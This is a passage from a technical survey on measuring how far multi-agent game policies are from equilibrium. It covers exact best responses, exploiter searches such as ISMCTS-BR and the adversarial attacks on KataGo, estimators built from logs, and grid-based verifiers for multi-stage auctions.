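The code uses a compact description called the sequence form. It represents each player's policy as a list, x for player 1 and y for player 2, with one entry for each sequence of that player's own observations and actions. Each entry is the product of the player's action probabilities along the sequence. The expected return is xᵀAy, where the matrix A holds the payoffs weighted by the probabilities of chance events. Multiplying A by one player's list gives a value for each of the other player's sequences, such as the −0.5 for calling and −0.75 for folding above. A single backward pass over the information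 states then finds the best actions.

This form is roughly a thousand times smaller than the full game tree. The matrix is still too large to store, so the program generates its entries as it needs them. In the four board games, the program divides the work among processor threads according to the 81 possible pairs of opening moves. In Liar's Dice, the bids are public and all the randomness comes at the start, so the program can compute payoffs in one pass over the bids. The calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds, depending on the game and the machine. The best-response routine in OpenSpiel, the standard software library for such games, ran out of memory on all five games on a machine with 256 gigabytes of memory.

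### Seven thousand runs with an exact measure

Rudolph and colleagues built these tools to test the common belief in the field that ordinary policy-gradient methods fail in games with hidden information and that researchers need algorithms designed around game theory.

They compared seven algorithms. NFSP is based on fictitious play, in which each new policy is a best response to the average of the earlier ones. PSRO is based on double oracle, which finds best responses to an equilibrium among the policies found so far. ESCHER adapts counterfactual regret minimisation, which reduces a player's regret separately at each information state. R-NaD is a less standard policy-gradient method that uses regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme policies. PPO, PPG and MMD are generic policy-gradient methods.

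They tried 50 settings of each algorithm's hyperparameters (the quantities, such as the learning rate, that the experimenter chooses before training), which made 350 configurations in all. They ran each configuration on all five games with three seeds, for a total of 5,250 runs of 10 million steps each. They then reran the five best configurations for each combination of game and algorithm with ten new seeds, which added 1,750 runs. The new seeds matter because the best of 50 configurations on three seeds may just have been lucky.

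None of the four specialised algorithms outperformed the generic methods, which did about as well as each other. ESCHER was uncompetitive on every game and PSRO on most, although in Dark Hex several PSRO configurations found an equilibrium on some seeds but not others. NFSP and R-NaD came close to the generic methods or matched them in a few cases. On average, the generic methods did best with a bonus for random behaviour of 0.05 to 0.2, well above the 0 to 0.01 that popular software libraries use by default. Poor tuning could therefore explain some of the generic methods' bad reputation.

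This doesn't vindicate plain policy gradient, which can cycle in games like rock-paper-scissors. All three generic methods also encourage randomness and limit the size of each update. They can also beat the other algorithms without reaching equilibrium. When Rudolph and colleagues checked their version of MMD against earlier published results, its approximate exploitability after 10 million steps was about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. A solver that stores the whole policy as a table reached about 0.0004 and 0.001, respectively.

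Rudolph and colleagues write that their results "unambiguously support" their hypothesis but do not establish that it is true. Four of their five games are alike, and they tested only one algorithm from each game-theoretic family, though some families have dozens of variants. Better hyperparameters may exist outside the range they searched. Preliminary experiments also suggested that every algorithm keeps improving after 10 million steps. Rudolph and colleagues say readers should scrutinise how they tuned the rival algorithms, since they had predicted that those algorithms would lose.

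Their criticism of how such algorithms are usually evaluated is separate from the ranking, and I think it is the more lasting contribution. Many earlier papers report exact exploitability only for tiny games such as Leduc Hold'em, a toy version of poker with 936 information states. An agent visits each of these states many times in training, so it succeeds by learning precise probabilities for a few familiar situations. In a large game, the agent must instead play well in a vast number of situations it has never seen.

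The alternative is to have trained agents play each other, but their wins and losses need not produce a consistent ranking. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock beats always playing scissors, while the equilibrium policy only breaks even against both. If all the opponents played scissors, always playing rock would look better than the equilibrium policy, although no policy is more exploitable. Researchers also use different opponents, so their results are hard to compare.

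Johanson and colleagues measured poker agents from a 2010 computer competition in thousandths of a big blind, a standard bet, per game. Hyperborean and PULPO lost only 3 and 9 per game on average to the top-ranked agent, but their exploitabilities were 135 and 399, compared with 750 for an agent that folds every hand. PULPO, which was designed to give up worst-case safety to win more from weak opponents, still won one of the competition's events. Which agent is better depends on whether the agents will face a known field of opponents or the worst possible one.

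Johanson and colleagues also found that an exact figure for a simplified game can be misleading. Poker programs of the time trained on a reduced version of poker that grouped similar hands together. During training, exploitability in the reduced game kept falling, but exploitability in real poker fell quickly and then slowly rose.

### What a small gap means outside two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, low exploitability limits what any opponent can win, even one the agent has never met. It also doesn't matter which equilibrium the players reach, because every equilibrium gives the same returns and policies from different equilibria can be paired without loss. A developer can therefore learn most of what they want to know from exploitability alone.

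None of this holds for games in general. In the Stag Hunt, NashConv is zero both when the two players hunt stag and when they both hunt hare. But if one player uses a policy from the first equilibrium and the other uses a policy from the second, the one hunting stag earns nothing.

A NashConv of zero doesn't rule out profitable coalitions either. Suppose three agents each earn 2 by acting honestly. If only one tries to collude, it earns 1, but if two collude, they earn 3 each and leave the third with 0. When all three are honest, no agent gains by deviating alone, so NashConv is zero. To detect profitable coalitions, the checker would have to search over joint changes by each pair and by all three agents, and the number of possible groups roughly doubles with each added agent.

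A small gap does not guarantee high welfare, as both-hare already shows. An approximate equilibrium can also have very different welfare from every exact one. Suppose two agents earn 100 each if both share their data and 1 each if both withhold it. If only one withholds, it earns 101 and the other earns 0. Whatever the other does, an agent earns 1 more by withholding, so the only equilibrium is for both to withhold, and they earn 2 in total. If both share, they earn 200 in total, and either would gain only 1, or 1% of its payoff, by withholding.

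The same game shows the difference between utility loss, which deviation gains measure, and distance in strategy space. A common measure of distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' action probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 1. The two sharing agents each lose 1 by not deviating, but their policies are at the maximum distance of 1 from the only equilibrium.

Conversely, in long games a policy can be close to a best response at every step and still have a large deviation gain. Suppose an agent must choose correctly at each of a hundred steps to earn a reward of 1, and it errs 1% of the time. Its policy is within 0.01 of a best response at every step, but it completes the whole task only 37% of the time, so its deviation gain is about 0.63.

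Nor does a NashConv of zero establish subgame perfection, as the two tit-for-tat agents described earlier show.

Utility loss is the right measure of whether any agent has a reason to change its policy. Distance matters for using an equilibrium to predict what the agents will do. Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues point out in *On nash-equilibria of approximation-stable games* that such prediction may be impossible even in principle if a game has equilibria that are far apart, or approximate equilibria far from any exact one. They define a class of games in which every joint policy with deviation gains of at most epsilon lies within a distance Δ of one particular equilibrium. In such a game, a gap of at most epsilon shows that the agents are near that equilibrium, provided Δ is small. In the Stag Hunt, Δ cannot be below 0.75 even when epsilon is zero, because each of the three equilibria is at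 least 0.75 from another.

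## Searching for profitable deviations in large games

Go has around 10^170 possible positions, so nobody can compute a best response to a Go program by working through the whole game. But with the other agents' policies fixed, a checker can still use ordinary single-agent training to find a policy that comes close. The policy that comes out of this training is called an exploiter. The procedure is:

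1. Freeze the policies of every agent except one.
2. Train a new policy for the remaining agent, rewarding it only with that agent's own return, until it has used up a budget set in advance.
3. Play the new policy against the frozen ones on fresh episodes and average its return.
4. Do the same for the agent's present policy, and subtract.
5. Repeat all this for each role, and report every gain with its margin of error and the budget behind it.

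The gain an exploiter finds means little unless we also know how many episodes, how much computing time and how many separate attempts the search used. An exploiter that finds no profitable deviation in a thousand episodes has ruled out much less than one that finds none in a billion. Access matters too, because an exploiter that can query a frozen agent about any situation has an easier task than one that can only play against it.

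### A lower bound, and how to break it

Whatever policy π_i′ the exploiter ends up with, it earns at most what the best policy would earn. Subtracting the agent's present return from both sides gives a bound on the deviation gain δ_i:

$$V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \ \le\ \max_{\pi_i''} V_i(\pi_i'', \pi_{-i})$$

$$V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi) \ \le\ \delta_i(\pi)$$

The argument doesn't depend on how anyone found the policy, so it holds for a trained network, a hand-written script or a human player. A large gain refutes the claim that the agents are at an equilibrium, but a small gain doesn't prove it.

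The inequality holds for true returns, but a checker has only estimates. Suppose the agents are at an exact equilibrium, the checker knows their present return, and returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 1. The checker trains 20 exploiters whose true returns all equal the present return, evaluates each on 1,000 episodes, and reports the highest estimate. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.032, and the highest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard errors too high. The checker therefore reports an average gain of about 0.06 when the true gain is zero.

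The remedy is to pick the winner on those episodes and then play it on new ones. With 10,000 new episodes the standard error is 0.01, and the estimate minus 1.64 standard errors is a lower limit that holds about 95% of the time. Replacing negative estimates with zero causes a similar problem, even though true deviation gains are never negative. With 100 agents at an exact equilibrium, each evaluated once on 1,000 episodes, it produces a NashConv of about 1.26 instead of zero.

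### From local best response to ISMCTS-BR

Poker researchers ran into this problem early, because no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10^160 decision points, compared with 10^14 for the limit version that Johanson and colleagues could search exactly. In 2016 Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling introduced local best response. At each decision, it uses the frozen agent's policy to calculate the probability of each hand the agent might hold. It then looks a short way ahead and scores the resulting positions with a simple rule, such as its expected winnings if both players only check or call from then on.

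Local best response is fast, but its results depend heavily on its settings. Against Slumbot, a strong no-limit poker program, it won 763 thousandths of a big blind per hand when it could choose among 56 bet sizes throughout. When Lisý and Bowling restricted it to checking or calling for the first two betting rounds, it won 3,763 thousandths. A true best response could never do better with fewer options, so the unrestricted search won at most about a fifth of what a true best response would have won.

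Timbers, Bard and colleagues, in *Approximate Exploitability*, which they first released in 2020, replaced the poker-specific rule with a neural network that learns to value positions. Their method, ISMCTS-BR, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations and concentrating on the promising ones. Each simulation goes as follows:

1. The search picks a complete game state that fits what the exploiter has seen, in proportion to how likely the frozen policy makes it.
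2. It plays forward from there. On the exploiter's turns it favours actions that have scored well, that the network recommends, or that it has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns it draws an action from the frozen policy.
3. When it reaches a situation that is not yet in the search tree, it adds the situation and takes the network's estimate of its value. If the game ends first, it takes the real result.
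4. It updates the scores along the path.

After the last simulation, the exploiter chooses its action according to how often the search tried each one.

In games with hidden information, it matters that the search samples states in the right proportions. In the simplified poker game of the previous section, player 1 bets with every high card and half of its low ones, so it has a high card two-thirds of the time when it bets. Calling is then worth −0.67 to player 2, and folding −1. A search that sampled the two cards equally often would estimate the value of calling as 0. Timbers and colleagues point out that earlier versions of this search did not sample from the correct probabilities, and so would not reach a true best response however long they ran.

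The network learns from the exploiter's own games. For each situation it outputs a value v and a recommended probability p(a) for each action a, and training reduces

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \hat\pi(a)\log p(a) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where z is the return the exploiter went on to earn, π̂(a) is the share of simulations that chose action a, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. Better values and recommendations make the next searches more effective, and those searches produce better training data. Each experiment needed roughly 128 of Google's TPU chips to play the games and four more to train the network.

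ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand against a reproduction of Slumbot. That is more than local best response won without the forced opening, but a third of what local best response won with it. Both figures are lower bounds on exploitability, so a checker should keep the higher one, provided the reproduction plays like the original.

Timbers and colleagues also used ISMCTS-BR to train exploiters against two Go agents built like AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program. The agents differed only in how their networks learned to value positions. One agent beat the other in about 77% of their games, but the exploiters won about 40% of their games against the stronger agent and 20% against the weaker one. Timbers and colleagues warn that a developer who chose between the agents on head-to-head results would ignore how each performs in the worst case.

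The warning is sound, but neither figure shows a deviation gain. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an exploiter that wins a share w of its games scores 2w − 1 on average. A copy of the frozen agent would win half its games, averaged over the two colours, and score 0. An exploiter with a 40% win rate scores −0.2, so the agent would do better not to deviate.

Timbers and colleagues got a very different result when they changed the training schedule. They trained the exploiter against an agent whose simulations per move increased from 1 to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800, and they report win rates of around 90%. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, interpret the same results as win rates of 90% against the agent without search and 65% at 800 simulations, which correspond to gains of 0.8 and 0.3.

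### Superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained exploiters on games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early versions and moving to later ones that searched more. The first exploiter, trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead on points. They then prohibited KataGo from passing until passing could not change the result, and trained a second exploiter with less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and captured the whole ring.

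KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an exploiter and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's network design was at fault. In the table, "visits" means the number of positions the frozen program searches before each move.

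| Frozen program | Exploiter's method | Visits | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | early pass | no search | 99.9% |
| KataGo, 2022, with passing fixed | ring | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| KataGo, 2022 | ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine defence rounds | new ring | 512 | 81% |
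| The same program | the same ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits, yet the exploiters that beat it lose to amateurs. Ordinary opponents would never have revealed the weakness. Self-play did not reveal it either, although idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. With the network design ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, because an agent that only plays opponents of equal strength may stop exploring.

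The win rates fall steeply as the frozen program searches more. *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research group FAR.AI, reports that another ring exploiter won 65% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Each search setting is in effect a different policy, and a checker should test the one that developers will deploy. By the strict arithmetic above, 27% shows no gain, and neither does the 42% that the last exploiter from the nine rounds won against the final defended program at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues still call that program vulnerable. This is reasonable because they also ask that a program avoid losing through blunders a human would not make, which is a different standard from a deviation gain.

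Their nine rounds also show how a failed search can mislead. Three of the intermediate programs seemed to resist the exploiters trained against them, and anyone who had stopped at one of those rounds would have reported a success. But the last exploiter beat all three, even at high search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these programs were no more robust than the final one, and that the earlier exploiters had got stuck during training.

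The defended programs learned to beat the exploiters they had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games. So a checker has to train a new exploiter, preferably from a different starting point, rather than reuse one from training. Tseng and colleagues did this for the exploiter that won 81% of its games, which used less than 5% of the defended program's compute.

### Cheaper searches and what they miss

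The standard procedure needs a separate training run for each agent. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, instead record one set of episodes in which the current policies play one another, and compute every agent's best response from it. They designed this for PSRO, which trains agents by repeatedly adding best responses to a growing population. Sharing the episodes halves the number needed for best responses with two players, and would divide it by n with n players.

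However, the recordings contain only what the current policies do. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game in which every situation came up in the recordings, the shortcut did almost no harm. In Leduc poker, which is larger, plain data sharing stopped improving at a clearly higher NashConv than separate training reached. The earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example is an extreme case, because the two cooperating pairs produce identical recordings even though only the unconditional cooperators could gain by defecting.

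Bighashdel and colleagues tried three remedies. The most conservative keeps the old policy wherever data are scarce, which avoids false improvements but misses real ones. Another runs separate training every tenth or thirtieth round. The third adds exploration: with probability δ, each agent replaces its usual action with a random one or with one from the best response it is currently learning. Exploring with the best response being learned came close to the accuracy of separate training while using half as many episodes.

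The drawback of exploration is that the exploiter learns to beat slightly different opponents. For two-player zero-sum games, Bighashdel and colleagues prove that if each response is within ε of the best against the exploring opponents, the final policies are an equilibrium to within ε + 2Rδ, where R is the range of possible payoffs and δ is the exploration probability. Their most successful version used δ = 0.5, which makes the bound ε + R. This guarantees nothing, because no deviation can gain more than R. The proof also seems to treat δ as the probability of exploring once per game, although the opponents explore with probability δ at every step. If δ is 0.1 and the opponent acts ten times, 65% of games contain at least one exploratory action. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

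A checker can also save computation by not starting a new search whenever the policies change. In ApproxED, Martin and Sandholm train a network that takes the whole joint policy as input and outputs a predicted best response for each agent. A checker could apply such a network to every saved version of the agents. Any policy it outputs still gives a valid lower bound on the largest gain from deviating, but a poor prediction gives a weak one. Networks tend to smooth abrupt changes, such as the jump in the Stag Hunt's best response at 3/4. When both agents hunt stag with probability 0.8, a network that smooths this jump might predict that the best response is to hunt stag with probability 0.73. This earns 3.146, less than the 3.16 the agent already earns, so the checker would miss the true gain of 0.04.

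Martin and Sandholm also offer a version that keeps ten candidate responses per agent and uses whichever is currently best. Lower-ranked candidates still receive some training, because otherwise one early leader can crowd out the rest. Both versions converged in small games where the rival methods cycled or diverged, including a three-player version of matching pennies. The largest poker game they tested had only 96 strategy dimensions across all three players, so it is unclear whether the predictions remain accurate for large neural policies. Because ApproxED trains the agents to lower the gain that the network finds, a low final value could mean that the agents have learned to avoid this particular network's attacks.

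Trying only existing policies, such as earlier versions of the agents or agents from other runs, takes the least compute because it requires no training. This is useful as a first pass, but it cannot find a new policy. If a population for rock-paper-scissors contains only rock and scissors, always playing rock appears to have a deviation gain of zero, although switching to paper would win every game. Policies from one training method probably also share its blind spots, as the Go programs did.

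*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) tests agents in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances, played here without communication. It restricts each exploiter to a sample of candidate moves, 64 at each of four levels of randomness, and the exploiter plays the best of them. In a quick version of this test, the agents trained by reinforcement learning were less exploitable than one trained to imitate humans, but the comparison was less clear with the strongest exploiters found for each agent. According to the paper, a group of agents could also score well on this test without being good at the game, by playing fixed moves and uniting against anyone who deviates.

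*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a more recent method that doesn't require training an exploiter. It searches for situations in which an agent fails, keeping a varied collection of them and modifying the most promising. The method is fast and works with any type of agent. But a situation in which the agent plays badly makes a deviation profitable only if an opponent can bring that situation about.

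### Estimating gains from logs

Sometimes a checker has only records of past play. The usual starting point is to reweight them, counting an action more heavily if the deviation would choose it more often than the logged policy did. A doubly robust estimator combines this with a model's guess. For a deviation π′ in a one-step game, with logged policy μ, rewards r and guesses q̂, it is

$$\hat V(\pi') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi'(a)\,\hat q(a) + \frac{\pi'(a_k)}{\mu(a_k)}\big(r_k - \hat q(a_k)\big)\right]$$

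Suppose agent 1 in the Stag Hunt hunted stag in 100 of 1,000 logged rounds, its partner did so 80% of the time, and the model predicts that stag earns 2.5 when the true figure is 3.2. The reward in the stag rounds exceeds the prediction by 0.7 on average, and each of those rounds has a weight of 10, so the correction is 10 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.7, which raises the estimate to 3.2. If the prediction had been right, the correction would have averaged zero even with wrong weights. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is accurate if either the model or the weights are correct.

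Kenshi Abe and Yusuke Kaneko extended such estimators to exploitability in two-player zero-sum Markov games, another name for stochastic games, and proved bounds on the error. The data must cover each player's possible deviations against the other player's current policy, but need not cover both players deviating at once. Even this is hard to satisfy for long deviations. If an agent takes some action 5% of the time at each step, and the deviation takes it ten times in a row, about one episode in ten trillion contains the full sequence. Without such episodes, the estimate depends on the model's extrapolation and may be too high or too low, so it is not a lower bound, unlike the gain of a tested exploiter. Searching the same logs for the best of many deviations also brings back the selection problem described above.

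Regret audits apply similar reasoning to companies that set prices by algorithm. Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed in 2024 that a regulator examine a seller's records and ask, for each price the seller used, whether some other price would have earned more on those same occasions. A seller passes if switching prices in this way would have earned it little more, which means it has low "calibrated regret". The auditor has to estimate sales at prices the seller did not post, so the original audit requires the seller's algorithm to give every price some chance of being chosen. A 2025 version by Hartline, Chang Wang and Zhang drops this requirement and assumes the highest regret consistent with the records. Both audits require the seller's costs, and a seller can pass by pretending its costs are higher than they are.

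Such an audit holds the rivals' recorded prices fixed and ignores how they would have reacted, so it does not measure the deviation gain in the repeated game. The two Prisoner's Dilemma agents that punish defection forever are at an equilibrium, but they would fail the audit because each has a regret of 2 per round, since defecting against a cooperator yields 5 instead of 3. This is the right result for a regulator, because sellers can use such threats to keep prices high. Checking for an equilibrium of the repeated game requires a test that lets the rivals respond.

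### When there are many agents

Training a separate exploiter for each of a thousand agents is usually impractical. If the agents have interchangeable roles and run identical copies of one policy, a single exploiter is enough, because every agent has the same deviation gain. NashConv is then a thousand times that gain. This shortcut doesn't work if agents with interchangeable roles were trained separately and ended up behaving differently.

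The exploiter must still be one agent that changes alone. When agents share a network, altering it and checking whether returns improve is easy, but this changes every agent at once. For example, suppose two cooperators in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma earn 3 each. If both switch to defection, they earn 1 each, so the shared policy looks impossible to improve, although either agent could gain 2 by defecting alone.

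Mean-field methods go further and replace the other agents with a summary of the population, such as the share that takes each action. They assume that no single agent can affect this share. Suppose N drivers choose between a back road that takes half an hour and a highway whose travel time in hours equals the share of drivers on it. Each driver takes the highway with probability 1/2. In the mean-field calculation, both routes take half an hour, so no driver can gain by changing routes. In the real game, a driver who takes the highway adds to their own travel time, so always taking the back road saves 1/(4N) hours on average. The saving is 90 seconds for 10 drivers and less than a second for 1,000.

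The error shrinks here as N grows because each driver has less influence. In other games, one agent can matter however large the group is. If a thousand agents cooperate until anyone defects and then all defect forever, a single defection ends cooperation permanently. A mean-field calculation that tracks only the share of cooperators leaves out this effect, so it gives a gain from defecting that does not exist.

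### Planting a known weakness

An exploiter may fail to find a profitable deviation because the policy is strong or because the exploiter is poor. One way to tell is to test the exploiter on policies with known weaknesses.

Timbers and colleagues did this before they turned to Go, and found it especially useful while developing their method. Against opponents that moved at random, ISMCTS-BR usually achieved at least 95% of the possible reward. Against an agent that always raised in no-limit poker, it reached only 77% of an estimated maximum. These opponents ignore the state of the game, so Timbers and colleagues also used partly trained policies in small games, where they could compute the exact NashConv. ISMCTS-BR recovered 94.9% to 99.9% of it.

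Two policies with nearly the same exploitability can differ in how hard they are to exploit. In Leduc poker, a policy that always folds has an exploitability of 1, and a partly trained one has 1.01, but ISMCTS-BR took longer to learn to beat the partly trained policy. A calibration test that uses only policies with crude weaknesses will therefore overstate the exploiter's ability.

A checker can test the exploiter by altering the agent under test to blunder after a particular sequence of moves. A hand-written policy that triggers the blunder gives a known gain for comparison. The checker then runs the exploiter over many seeds, with the same budget as in the real test, and repeats this with longer and rarer triggers. If a trigger needs five specific moves and the exploiter starts by choosing randomly among ten moves each time, it will trigger the blunder about once in 100,000 episodes. With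 a budget of 10,000 episodes and no earlier feedback to guide it, the exploiter has less than a 10% chance of ever triggering it.

If the exploiter finds the planted blunder in all 20 runs, its true success rate could still be as low as 86% at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to weaknesses like the planted one. An exploiter that reliably rediscovers KataGo's early pass may still miss the ring attack, which took far more training to find.

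## Proving that no large deviation gain was missed

The gain an exploiter finds is a lower bound on the largest gain available from deviating, so a failed search does not prove that no profitable deviation exists. Establishing that agents are at an approximate equilibrium requires an upper bound on that largest gain, which also covers deviations nobody tried.

Testing a finite set of deviations can give such a bound if every untested deviation is close to a tested one, and close deviations earn similar returns. Suppose an agent chooses a price, its return changes by at most L for each unit change in the price, and the set G of tested prices has a member within w of every possible price. If each estimated return V̂ is within η of the true one, then

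$$\delta_i(\pi) \ \le\ \max_{\pi_i' \in G} \hat V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \hat V_i(\pi) + Lw + 2\eta$$

With L = 2, w = 0.01 and η = 0.005, the true gain exceeds the measured one by at most 0.03. Most work in this area focuses on justifying the last two terms for policies more complicated than a single price.

### Sampling error alone

If each agent has only a short list of strategies, the checker can test them all, and Lw disappears. Sampling error remains in many such games, because nobody has the payoff table and the checker must estimate each entry by running a simulator. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Enrique Areyan Viqueira, Amy Greenwald and co-authors, 2019) derives error bounds that hold for every payoff at once. If every estimate is within η of the true payoff, every deviation gain in the estimated game is within 2η of the true gain, because a gain is the difference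 between two payoffs. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) explains that the approximate equilibria of the estimated game therefore include all the true equilibria, and any others are still approximate equilibria of the real game.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, gives a sample size. For K payoffs between −1 and 1, all the estimates are within η with probability at least 1 − α if the checker runs each joint strategy

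$$N = \frac{2}{\eta^2}\,\ln\frac{2K}{\alpha}$$

times. Suppose three agents have ten strategies each, and the checker wants every deviation gain to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. There are 1,000 joint strategies and 3,000 payoffs, and η must be 0.01. N comes to about 234,000, or 234 million simulations for the whole game.

Checking one pure joint strategy takes far fewer samples. The checker needs only the candidate and the 27 joint strategies in which one agent deviates, which together involve 30 payoffs. N falls to about 142,000 and the total to 4 million. Halving the permitted error would quadruple either total.

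The same estimates can be used for the outside criterion W. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) extends the approach to other "well-behaved" properties of a game. Total welfare is a simple case, because if each of three estimated payoffs is within 0.01 of its true value, their sum is within 0.03 of the true total.

Like any test restricted to existing policies, this leaves open what a strategy outside the list would earn.

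### A verifier for games with a few stages

*Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler, 2023) addresses games in which the list is infinite because agents' signals and actions can each take any value in a range. A typical example is an auction that sells identical items one after another to bidders who each want only one. Each bidder's signal is its private valuation of an item, plus anything it learns from earlier rounds.

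Their verifier estimates one agent's deviation gain, which they call its utility loss, while the other agents keep their trained policies:

1. Divide the range of signals into cells and the range of actions into grid points, usually 64 of each. From now on, a deviation is a step function, which picks one grid action for each cell and uses it for every signal in that cell.
2. Draw a starting state at random, note which cell the agent's signal falls in, and let the other agents act.
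3. Continue the game separately for every grid action the agent could take. Do the same at each later stage. With two stages and 64 actions, one starting state branches into 4,096 complete histories.
4. Repeat this for millions of starting states.
5. Start with the last stage. In each cell, average the payoffs that followed each action and keep the action with the highest average. Then move back a stage and do the same, assuming that the agent will use the actions already chosen for later stages.
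6. Average the resulting returns over the cells of the first stage. Subtract the agent's present return, estimated from separate simulations.

The first stage alone has 64^64 possible step functions, roughly 4 × 10^115. The verifier can optimize each cell separately, as in the exact calculation for the simplified poker game, so it never has to list them. Because of the branching in step 3, every starting state also provides data on every deviation.

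### The limit theorem and the square root of 2

Pieroth and colleagues prove that, if the number M of starting states grows without limit and then the grid becomes ever finer, the verifier's estimate ends up at or above the true gain:

$$\lim_{D \to \infty}\ \lim_{M \to \infty}\ \ell_i^{\text{ver}}(\pi)\ \ge\ \sup_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi)$$

D measures how fine the grid is, and the supremum is taken over pure, Lipschitz continuous deviations. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The other agents' policies and the rules that produce signals and chance events must also be Lipschitz continuous. Signals and actions must be bounded, and payoffs must be continuous.

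Pieroth and colleagues show with a small example why the other agents' policies cannot be arbitrary. A leader picks a number, and a follower sees it and plays 1 if it is exactly √2 and −1 otherwise. The leader's payoff equals the follower's action. Suppose the leader currently picks 1 and earns −1. It could earn 1 by picking √2, so its deviation gain is 2. But the verifier tries only a grid of multiples of 1/2^D, and √2 is irrational, so the verifier reports a gain of zero however fine the grid is.

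Requiring continuity excludes this follower but allows one that causes nearly the same problem. Suppose its action rises in a straight line from −1 to 1 as the leader's number comes within a millionth of √2, then falls back in the same way. This policy is Lipschitz continuous, so the theorem applies. But the nearest multiple of 1/64 is more than 0.007 away from √2, so a grid with that spacing still shows a gain of zero. A fine enough grid would find the peak, but the theorem doesn't specify how fine, because it gives no rate of convergence. Pieroth and colleagues consider Lipschitz continuity a mild assumption because standard neural networks satisfy it, but these networks can still react very sharply to small changes in their input.

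### Errors that pull in opposite directions

The verifier overestimates the gain if it runs too few simulations, because the action with the best average in each cell was partly lucky, like the best of many exploiters. Too coarse a grid makes it underestimate the gain, because the best step function does worse than the best policy.

Pieroth and colleagues ran the verifier on a two-stage auction with three bidders at a known equilibrium, where the true gain is zero. The estimated gain was far too high when they ran few simulations. It became slightly negative once they ran enough, and it approached zero as they refined the grid. A negative estimate means the agent's current policy beats every step function on the grid. A true deviation gain is never negative, so the grid must be too coarse to capture the best response.

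For an upper bound, using too few simulations is a safer error than using too coarse a grid, because it makes the test stricter. The two errors can also cancel and give an estimate near zero, which is a reason to repeat the calculation with more simulations and a finer grid.

The games below have known equilibria, so the middle column can show how much an agent loses by playing its trained policy instead of the equilibrium policy when the others play the equilibrium. All the agents trained with PPO, one of the generic policy-gradient methods compared earlier, and the figures are averages over ten runs.

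| Game | Loss against the known equilibrium | Verifier's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First-price auction, two stages | 0.0000 | 0.0003 |
| First-price auction, four stages | 0.0000 | −0.0016 |
| Second-price auction, two stages | −0.0001 | 0.0020 |
| Second-price auction, four stages | 0.0000 | 0.0039 |
| Price competition, second firm | 0.0435 | −0.0031 |

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction it pays the highest losing bid. Valuations run from 0 to 1, and a bidder in the two-stage second-price auction earns 0.25 on average at equilibrium, so an error of 0.002 is just under 1% of its return. This accuracy is good, especially since auctions break the theorem's assumptions because a bidder's payoff jumps when its bid passes the highest rival bid.

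The last row is less reassuring, because the supposed upper bound is probably below the true gain. In this game, one firm posts a price, the other sees it and responds, and the lower price wins the market. The second firm loses 0.0435 by not playing its equilibrium policy, but the verifier finds no profitable deviation, even with 128 grid points. One figure is computed against the first firm's equilibrium policy and the other against its trained policy, but these policies are very close. The grid is the likely cause, since the second firm often does best by matching its rival's price exactly, and a step function must charge one price for a whole cell of rival prices. The loss is small compared with the second firm's equilibrium return of about 2.27.

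A two-stage game takes about two minutes on one graphics card, and a similar four-stage game takes about five hours. To fit the four-stage auction into memory, Pieroth and colleagues had to cut the grid from 64 points to 16.

### Asymmetric play between identical bidders

The verifier also helped identify an equilibrium that Pieroth and colleagues could not find in the literature. Economists usually assume that bidders in identical positions will use identical strategies, partly because this leaves only one strategy to solve for. In the symmetric equilibrium of the two-stage second-price auction with three such bidders, each bids half their valuation in the first stage and their full valuation in the second.

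When Pieroth and colleagues gave each bidder its own network, training consistently ended away from the symmetric equilibrium. In the first stage, two bidders bid more than they would at that equilibrium and the third bid less. In the second stage, all three bid their full valuations. The third bidder won less often but made more when it won. The verifier estimated each bidder's deviation gain at between 0.0005 and 0.0009, which is good evidence of an approximate equilibrium, though the table above shows that errors of this size are normal.

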